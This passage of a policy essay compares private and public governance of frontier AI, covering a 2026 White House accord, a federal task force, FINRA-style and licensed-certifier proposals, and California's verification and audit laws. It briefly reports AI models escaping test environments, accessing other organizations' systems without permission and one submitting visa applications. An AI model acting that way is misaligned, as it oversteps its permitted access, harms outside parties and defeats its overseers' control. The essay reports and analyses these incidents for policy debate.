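A licensing system, however, would normally have published criteria and a way to challenge a refusal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not release it. On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). YouTube's confidential licenses with big rightsholders raise the same problem, but with the framework, the government is one of the parties keeping the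 terms secret.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four steps. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls.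 An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

When the clause about breaking into systems appeared, Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

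Companies listed on a stock exchange check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But outside auditors apply standards that their clients did not write, and US law punishes executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The six AI companies, by contrast, agreed to meet regularly and develop their own standards.

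The accord also carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and gave a commercial reason for trusting it. He said that the companies would be at stake if something went wrong and that "they're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This reasoning is plausible for a failure that customers would notice and blame on one company, but weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers or nobody can trace it to a particular model. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised to. The accord left open writing them into law later.

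The accord has three of the five parts: a general rule, several layers of detection, and a committee to decide what to do about problems. It has no penalty or appeal, so it is closer to a promise to build private compliance systems than to a working system.

The administration has since tried to make the promise more definite. On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behavior by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration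 to exert more power over the companies.

The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of its vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

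On December 3 the six companies accepted dates for their commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

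On this schedule, a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check. The schedule sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the controls are supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody has yet defined. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so there were no completed audits under this schedule to judge.

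### Who may see a dangerous discovery

Labs also control what the public learns about their models' discoveries. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them.

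On December 5 the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Faisal reports that the White House and the six signatories of the accord had given a similar reassurance two days earlier.

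Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the product's maker privately, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish. This is harder with cryptography, because very many products depend on the same few methods and no single company can replace them all. Someone has to decide who learns of a weakness before the methods are replaced. In this case two companies decided, while in contact with an agency that could itself use broken codes.

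They may have had no better choice at the time, since publishing a working attack would have helped criminals first. But outside cryptographers and the banks and hospitals that rely on the reassurance cannot check it without seeing the findings. The new safeguards could also affect legitimate research. Cryptographers test ciphers by trying to break them, and a graduate student who asks a model for help with this may now get a refusal.

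In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, secrecy can allow time to replace the weak methods only if the people who must replace them learn enough to start.

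### Content ID and AI safeguards compared

Content ID gives rightsholders a standard to enforce and a financial reason to report what it misses. AI safeguards have no equivalent group to report their misses. The people whom a missed harmful request would hurt mostly have no connection to the lab, and they usually find out only after the harm has happened.

| | Content ID | Classifiers and account bans | Safety frameworks |
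|---|---|---|---|
| What the system matches against | Files of particular songs, films and broadcasts | Descriptions and examples of forbidden requests and answers | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Who supplies the standard | Approved rightsholders, within YouTube's rules | The lab | The lab |
| Who is harmed by an error | The uploader if a claim is wrong; the rightsholder if the system misses a copy | The user if a refusal or ban is wrong; third parties if the system misses a misuse | The lab and its customers if a delay is needless; the public if a release is unsafe |
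| Who can appeal | The uploader, first to the claimant and then through the legal process | Banned users, to the lab; usually nobody for a single refusal | Nobody outside the lab |
| What a miss costs | Usually money, which the rightsholder can often recover | Anything from a small fraud to mass deaths | Possibly mass deaths, which nobody can undo |

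## The case for leaving the rules to private systems

The White House accord lets AI companies develop their own standards, and some people approve. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions open. The legal scholars Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo and the policy researcher Dean Ball make the fullest arguments for private rules. Mueller and Yoo want companies, academics and civil society groups to write voluntary standards together. Ball wants governments to license private bodies that certify AI developers, and to shield certified developers from some lawsuits. All three doubt that a government agency can write good detailed rules for a technology that changes this fast.

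### The best available second choice

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards should be compared with regulation as it works in practice, not with an ideal system. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick to adapt, specific enough to follow and cheap to enforce. They argue that no institution can achieve all of this, because the goals conflict. Public consultation makes rules more accountable but slower, and detailed rules are easier to follow but go out of date sooner. Rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an imaginary one is what they call the "nirvana fallacy", a term they take from the economist Harold Demsetz.

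A standard is a document that specifies how to do something, such as test a medical AI system or report a flaw in a model. Most standards come from specialized bodies that work by consensus, and companies choose whether to adopt them. A joint committee of two international bodies, ISO and IEC, has issued dozens of AI standards since it started this work in 2017. Content ID is much less open, since YouTube designed it and decides who may use it.

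The first advantage Mueller and Yoo see in private systems is expertise. The people who build AI systems see new abilities and failures before anyone else, and agencies struggle to hire them when new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector. Ball adds that Congress might underfund an AI regulator even if both parties supported it. His example is the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has bipartisan backing but too little funding and outdated computer systems.

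But experts who work for the companies can slant a standard in ways that other participants don't notice. Mueller and Yoo accept this. If civil society groups make up 15% of a standards body, the other 85% can sometimes declare a consensus over their objections, so Mueller and Yoo propose requiring agreement within each group separately. They also suggest that governments could pay for poorer groups to take part. Currently, independent experts cannot join the ISO and IEC work directly, and the main standard for managing AI costs about $250 to read.

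The second advantage of private rules is speed. European officials spent more than a year drafting the EU's AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve a particular purpose. Then ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and lawmakers had to overhaul the draft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and a California bill, SB 1047, would have set a similar threshold at 10²⁶. Within months of the governor's veto of SB 1047, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computation. A standards body can revise such a threshold once its members agree, and a lab can change its usage policy in days.

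A lab can also loosen its policy in days, whereas the slow procedures that frustrate regulators give people outside the company time to object. Mueller and Yoo warn that standards written too early may create only an illusion of safety. They cite the contest in the 1980s and early 1990s between two sets of rules for connecting computer networks. ISO planned an elaborate design in advance, with the backing of many governments, and lost to engineers who insisted on seeing working software before they approved anything. That approach works well for network protocols, but with a dangerous AI model, the public bears the risk while engineers find out what works.

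Third, a company can follow one private standard in every country, while laws generally stop at the border and governments have repeatedly failed to agree on digital issues such as privacy. Inside the United States, The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) warns that state lawmakers are tempted to regulate beyond their borders, which the Constitution restricts. But Mueller and Yoo concede that private standards work internationally only where national laws don't contradict them. Governments also try to influence the private bodies that set standards. In one leadership election at a telecommunications standards body, Chinese companies' representatives reportedly had to bring back proof that they had voted for the candidate from Huawei.

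### The freedom to leave

People can also abandon a private rule-maker that governs badly. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, grew tired of slow debates at the main internet standards group, so he and other browser developers founded their own standards body. Mueller and Yoo compare this to a model by the economist Charles Tiebout, in which towns must provide good services because residents can move away. Ball asks why Americans, who generally distrust monopolies, assume that regulation should be one.

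But the people who can leave are often not the people who need protection. Berners-Lee was helping to write the rules. Ana, the music critic whose review received a Content ID claim, would have to give up her YouTube audience to move to another large site with much the same rules. An AI lab's customers can switch models more easily, at least if they haven't built a product on one. But if a stranger uses an AI model to harm someone, the victim can't protect themselves by switching providers.

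Developers who can choose their rule-maker may choose the weakest one. Mueller and Yoo reply that a company that openly preferred lax standards would risk a public backlash and stricter laws. They cite research showing that companies often stay under private rules they dislike because they would lose too much by leaving. This is reassuring if the rules are strict and the company wants to escape them. But YouTube can keep a rule Ana thinks is unfair because she, too, would lose too much by leaving.

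### The defense of Content ID

Content ID does well by many of these measures. It turned infringing wedding videos into licensed ones that earn money for rightsholders, without Congress having to design the system.

YouTube has also corrected its rules faster than Congress usually does. It has changed how it handles disputed revenue and shortened the deadline for appeals, while the waiting period for counter-notices in the 1998 copyright act remains unchanged. Content ID's country-by-country instructions would be hard to arrange by treaty.

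YouTube built Content ID without a new statute, but it needed the pressure of existing copyright law. Viacom was suing it at the time, and the law allowed heavy damages. Rightsholders, who could threaten YouTube's survival, got a system that automatically finds their works and pays them. Uploaders with a good fair use argument had no comparable leverage, and when they dispute a claim, the claimant is the first to judge it. Content ID therefore gives some support to private rules backed by a serious risk of lawsuits, but it is much weaker evidence of what a company would build without that risk.

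### Ball's bargain

Voluntary standards need this kind of pressure too, because many of them cost money and bring the company no immediate benefit. Mueller and Yoo rely partly on the threat of new regulation and partly on tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. A company that follows a recognized standard can cite that in court as evidence that it acted reasonably, so fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to adopt the standard. Ball also wants to use this fear, by offering developers protection from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight.

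Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the following arrangement:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. Developers can apply to whichever body they prefer, or to none.
3. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
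4. Nobody can bring a tort suit against a certified developer over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The body can take this protection away from a developer that breaks its standards.
6. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the license of one that neglects its job.

The idea of competing private regulators comes from an earlier version of Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Ball hopes competition will keep costs down and encourage new methods, such as using AI to monitor developers.

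Competition could also produce a race to the weakest standard, so Ball's proposal makes each developer share the risk of a bad certifier. If the commission revokes a certifier's license, every developer it certified loses protection. Ball gives an example in *Putting Private Governance into Action*, an earlier version of the proposal in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. A certifier quietly lets one lab skip an expensive defense against a known attack, and thieves steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. State officials investigate, and the certifier loses its license. A second lab, which did nothing wrong, also loses its protection until it finds another certifier. This risk should lead labs to avoid certifiers with a reputation for laxity.

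Revocation might work well if there were many certifiers of similar size. But if most leading labs used the same one, revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. A certifier that was only a little too lenient could probably keep its license for years.

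California has considered a similar bill, SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, though he said he had no role in any legislation. The Dispatch reported that the appropriations committee held the bill.

### What the lab gains and the victim loses

Suppose a criminal uses a lab's model to write attack code and breaks into the hospital where Dana runs computer security. The hospital spends $2 million repairing the damage. The lab had a safeguard that would have stopped the criminal but carelessly left it out of one version of the model.

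Today the hospital can sue the criminal, if they can be found, and it can try suing the lab. According to an article in Lawfare, developers already owe a duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The hospital would have to prove that the lab was negligent and that this negligence caused the hospital's loss. Even if it won the full $2 million, it might keep only about $1 million, since Ball estimates that roughly half of tort awards goes to lawyers and other costs.

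If the lab were certified under Ball's plan, the hospital would get no compensation from it, because certification would still protect the lab from liability for ordinary carelessness. Ball contrasts tort law with the federal program for vaccine injuries, which delivers about 85% of its money to victims, but his plan has no compensation fund. Under the copyright safe harbor, rightsholders lose damages but can have the infringing material removed. The hospital would get only a lower chance of being attacked, provided the certifier's standards work.

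The lab would no longer face lawsuits over customers' misuse, and it could show its certificate to cautious buyers. In return, it would pay for audits and any safeguards the certifier required. It would remain liable if, for example, a model escaped from one of its own tests and defrauded people, and it would still have to obey consumer protection and civil rights laws. It could leave at any time and would lose only its protection from the misuse lawsuits. Ball described his first version, which covered all tort liability, as "all upside" for developers. The hospital could not choose whether to join or leave, because the lab's decision would bind everyone its customers might harm.

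Ball suggests that legislators could limit the shield to incidents with less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, the shield could disappear, or courts could presume that the lab took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Labs would still have some reason to fear a disaster, but the limit would not help a hospital that lost $2 million.

Ball's main defense of the shield is that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. If someone commits fraud by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money, and they would leave the first AI safety standards to judges and juries without technical training. The phone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't write its customers' lies, while a lab's model may write the attack code and the lab can train it to refuse.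 Ball also acknowledges that many industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas his plan would leave oversight optional.

Other scholars would make developers pay more. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. A post from the Institute for Law & AI explains that a company facing the full cost of an accident has reason to spend up to that amount to prevent it. If a $100,000 safeguard would prevent a 10% chance of the hospital's $2 million loss, it would save $200,000 on average, so a lab that had to pay for the loss would buy it. A shielded lab has much less reason to buy it unless its certifier requires it.

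Fear of lawsuits can also make companies less careful. A lab that investigates an unlikely danger creates evidence that the danger was foreseeable, so its lawyers may prefer that it not investigate. This worry is serious when society depends on the labs to discover the risks of their own models. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan shares it, but he concludes that frontier AI needs robust regulation before harm occurs.

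Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, likes the general approach but doubts that the liability shield would attract labs when it mattered most. A lab that believed it was about to release a world-changing system might not care about lawsuits years later, and could opt out. Ball concedes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes. But if lawsuits hardly worry a lab in such cases, protection from them is little reward for joining. Leicht thinks government would still need the power to step in before a release, and worries that it would lose the expertise to do so if private bodies handled all the routine work.

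## The case for private checkers licensed and supervised by government

Ball's plan lets each lab decide whether to accept private oversight. Supporters of a middle view would keep the private experts but remove most of that choice. Government would decide what AI companies must achieve and who may check them, and private bodies would design the tests and inspect the companies.

Hadfield and Clark justify this split by pointing to two deficits, one technical and one democratic. Legislatures can demand that an AI system be safe or fair, but they struggle to turn that demand into a test an engineer can run. Almost every government that has tried to regulate AI has therefore turned to technical standards bodies outside government. That creates the democratic deficit, because voters cannot remove an industry committee that misjudges how much risk to people's health or the economy is worth accepting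 for a more useful product. Hadfield and Clark would leave such trade-offs to elected governments and the engineering to private firms.

Setting a rule and checking compliance with it are hard to separate completely. Suppose a law says that no model may give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. A checker still has to decide whether to test the model with novices or trained biologists, how many attempts they get, and how much the model must improve their results for its help to count as meaningful. Each decision changes which models pass. Government can review these decisions only if it employs people who understand them.

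### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark call their mechanism a regulatory market. Banks, for example, use AI to approve payments. A legislature might set a limit of one fraudulent payment in every 50,000 that a bank approves. Private regulators would apply for licenses by showing that their methods will keep banks under the limit, and every bank would have to hire a licensed regulator. One regulator might send inspectors twice a year, while another might write software that samples transactions every night. The government would audit the regulators against the same limit, and a regulator whose banks kept exceeding it would risk losing its license and all its customers.

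Unlike a developer under Ball's plan, the bank cannot opt out. The target can also be a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars. A private regulator could work in many countries by getting a license in each. Governments could also accept tests done abroad under a shared standard. Clark works for Anthropic, which might have to buy these services.

Competition could make the checking better. A private regulator that invents a faster and more accurate test can charge less, disturb its clients less and still meet the government's target. Hadfield and Clark think AI governance needs such inventions and that the public sector is unlikely to produce them. But a bank, like a lab choosing among Ball's certifiers, might prefer a regulator that asks few questions, so the government must be able to tell efficient regulators from lax ones.

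With payment fraud, a government can judge checkers by their results, because frauds are common and countable. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a careful checker's clients together have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lax checker's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the careful checker would have a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lax one would still have a 90% chance. A government that waited for results would probably see no difference between them.

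The government would have to judge the checkers' tests. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that officials would need to develop and run their own tests to do this, duplicating the checkers' work. This is a serious problem for frontier AI but a much smaller one for AI in hiring or lending, where harm shows up in ordinary statistics. Hadfield and Clark themselves do not expect regulatory markets to work everywhere.

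Government also needs to know what the labs are building before it can set sensible targets. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they used, how they tested the model and what risks they know of. They would not have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The government could then halt a dangerous model's commercial use by suspending its registration.

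### How FINRA is funded and supervised

Thomas would rather have a single body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has supervised such organizations since 1934, and Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities, and more than 3,000 firms belong. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, so it does not depend on Congress for money. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

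FINRA writes the detailed rules, but the SEC can add to them or delete them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the public then has 60 days to comment while the SEC considers whether to reverse it. A major revision needs the SEC's approval first. Approval often takes a few months, which is slower than a lab changing its usage policy but much faster than Congress passing a law.

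FINRA also inspects its members. It can fine a broker, order repayment to customers, or permanently ban the broker from the business. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A shop that loses the ability to accept card payments under Mastercard's rules has no comparable way to appeal to a public body.

Critics accuse FINRA of favoring the firms that pay for it. An AI version might have only a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. Thomas acknowledges this danger but thinks officials could watch a dozen labs more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers.

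### A FINRA for AI

Thomas made the proposal in April 2026, while a student at Harvard Law School. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a similar plan in June for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On July 14, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for a similar standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

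Thomas's main argument is that competition discourages safety testing. A lab that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later, loses customers and may struggle to raise money for the next model. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases and said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. If every lab had to run the same tests, none would fall behind by running them. A statute could also let the labs agree on those tests without breaking antitrust law, as one does for brokers.

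This works only if the labs have to take part. Thomas wants Congress to require participation from any company with a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. The supervising agency would adjust that threshold, because labs that set it themselves could use it to burden or exclude rivals. Google would start with the same number and then replace it with a measure of what models can do. Developers of frontier models would become members of the FARO, but Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

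Hassabis proposes two stages. At first, labs would voluntarily share models with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He sets no date for the second stage. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory. Without one, a lab that disliked the results could keep arguing that the tests were not robust enough to enforce.

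The proposals also differ in what they would check. Thomas would test models directly, including those a lab uses only internally. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the lab would have to submit further results before deploying it. If the lab deployed it without doing so, the body could suspend the model, fine the lab and, in extreme cases, bar it from operating.

Google would begin more gently, with a yearly audit of whether each lab had followed its own safety framework. A lab that had promised little could therefore pass easily. Each lab could respond to the findings before the report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. Google would add audits against common standards once those existed.

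Hassabis wants the standards body to build tests the labs have never seen, since a lab that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the risks became serious enough.

All of this assumes that the tests measure danger reasonably well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science for measuring it. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks, and a certificate may mean little after a system has changed. The article adds that the testing body would become a prime target for foreign spies, a problem FINRA never had, because a test that reveals how to break into a power grid is a national security secret.

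### Who would run it and who could overrule it

In his essay, Hassabis asks for independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he wants most members to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Thomas thinks political judgment and experience of adversarial oversight matter more than scientific eminence. He first suggested a seat for every member company, but now prefers that the labs elect a smaller group of representatives and that independent governors outnumber them by two or three.

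Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. That should produce governors whom the labs respect. It would also let the labs' representatives reject anyone they expected to be too strict.

In each proposal, industry would provide most or all of the money, partly to pay engineers, whose salaries Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year each. In April he proposed charging the labs fees, but by July he favored a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would give any single lab less financial leverage, although Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

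The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, comparing companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that industry pay for shared testing equipment while neutral funders pay for the work of defining "safe". This division seems sensible, because a biased definition would distort every later test.

In Thomas's design, a government agency would have to approve each rule. It could also order the body to propose a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate, which would give the labs a reason to write serious rules themselves. A lab could appeal a decision against it to the board, the agency and then a federal court. Thomas describes no equivalent appeal for someone who thinks the body has passed a dangerous model, although the agency could enforce the rules itself.

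It is hard to choose an agency to supervise the private checkers, because the SEC knows how to supervise such bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate cyber or biological threats. Thomas would build a new supervisor from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department.

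None of these would be free of political control. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the private board for independence, because the president could not remove its members. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) similarly prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios.

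However, the Constitution limits how much government power Congress may give to private bodies, and therefore how independent a private board can be. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. Thomas would address the constitutional limit by having the agency approve every rule. Some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to rewrite the rules, which would let a politically motivated supervisor take over the drafting. Thomas would restrict such edits to the body's defined subjects and let courts review them.

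### The stalled order

The idea advanced quickly in Washington after the government's improvised restrictions on new models that summer. Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of models that an export-control order had frozen. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" and that he hoped the new body would be working before the end of 2026.

Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that the plan's tests and funding were still unclear.

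The idea has some unexpected supporters. Kahn reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also backed it, a year after the outlet published a case for abolishing FINRA. Thomas sees a possible deal in which people worried about safety would get binding rules, while the industry would help write them and might avoid a patchwork of state laws.

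The administration circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but the effort had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even with an order, Thomas argues, Congress would have to act to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs and make compliance a condition of selling AI to the government.

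The White House accord of September 29 created no self-regulatory organization. The idea could still return, since the government's AI task force has not settled its approach. The task force communicates with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which Thomas wanted to turn into the new regulator. The Forum would still need legal authority, compulsory membership and a supervisor.

### California's verification law

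While the federal plan stalled, California passed SB 813, a much looser version of licensed checking. An appropriations committee had once held the bill back, but the legislature passed it at the end of August 2026, and the governor signed it on September 9. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the first such AI safety law in the nation.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of approving independent verification organizations. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and develop procedures for suspending or removing an organization. The law sets no date for the first approval. Grounds for removal must include false statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

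These organizations assess the risks of AI systems and models and work out how to measure those risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. This partly answers Thomas's complaint in April that the bill gave AI companies no direct role in setting standards. Thomas's other complaint, that a voluntary scheme cannot stop labs from undercutting one another on safety, still applies because no developer has to hire a verification organization.

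A verification organization may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Independence can be hard to secure even without a fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack involving OpenAI's own agents.

Verification gives a developer little legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If Dana's hospital sued a lab after a criminal used the lab's model to break in, the lab could present its audit as evidence of care, but the hospital could still win by showing that the lab had carelessly left out a safeguard. Ball's plan would block such a claim.

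California considered giving developers more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption, which made the final law fairer to victims but gave labs less reason to volunteer for certification.

The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It covers audits of the internal controls companies need to comply with California's AI laws. An auditor might check, for example, whether a lab has the controls it needs to follow its published safety framework. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. Anyone will be able to report a registered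 auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

Registered auditors may not check their own work or have business interests that would compromise their judgment. They may not assign someone to audit a company where that person did related work in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law forbids this only during the audit, so an auditor hoping for such a job could still have a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

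The public will be able to look up an auditor's qualifications and methods, but the auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

| | Regulatory markets | A FINRA for AI (Thomas's version) | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Government sets the outcomes; private regulators write the detailed requirements | The industry body, with the supervising agency's approval | The state helps identify standards; each verification organization proposes its own methods |
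| Who pays | Companies buy the service from a private regulator | Computing providers pay a levy and pass on the cost | A developer can pay the organization it hires |
| Whether joining is compulsory | Yes, but companies choose their regulator | Yes, for US frontier developers | No |
| Who can overrule | Government, which licenses and audits the regulators | The supervising agency, then a federal court | The state can remove a verification organization; a court decides how much its audit counts |

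## The case against letting private systems stand in for law

Critics of private governance make three arguments that people often treat as one. The democratic argument is that the public should be able to remove whoever makes the rules that bind it. The rights argument is that a private system can punish people without telling them the rule, giving reasons or offering an impartial judge. The economic argument is that companies police what threatens their own revenue and neglect harm to everyone else. Someone could accept one argument and reject the others, and each problem needs a different remedy.

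### Rules the public cannot vote out

A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. A federal appeals court wrote in a 1996 case about software licenses that "strangers may do as they please". Tang argues in *Privatizing Copyright* that this no longer holds on the largest platforms. When Facebook and a music publisher agree on what may appear in users' videos, Facebook uses its terms of service to apply the agreement to millions of people who had no part in it and cannot read it because it is confidential.

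Tang's main evidence is a standard contract between Facebook and independent music publishers, which leaked in 2018. It lets a publisher have a video removed because a songwriter objects to it. In 1990, Congress deliberately limited moral rights, which let creators stop offensive uses of their work, to visual art such as paintings and sculptures. The contract also never mentions fair use. Tang cites a film that played a few seconds of John Lennon's "Imagine" to criticize the song's message. Lennon's heirs sued, but a court refused to block the film because it considered the use fair. Tang argues that if the filmmakers had released it only on Facebook, the heirs could have had it removed just by objecting.

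Another clause treats videos from business accounts as unauthorized if they use the publisher's music without a separate license. Ana would need that license if she posted her album review from a business page.

Private terms can also change public law. In a fair use case, judges consider whether the copyright owner could have sold a license for the use. Suppose newspapers start paying for the snippets in their music reviews because Facebook leaves them no choice. A music publisher can then cite those payments in court as evidence that reviewers need a license. The legal scholar James Gibson calls this "doctrinal feedback".

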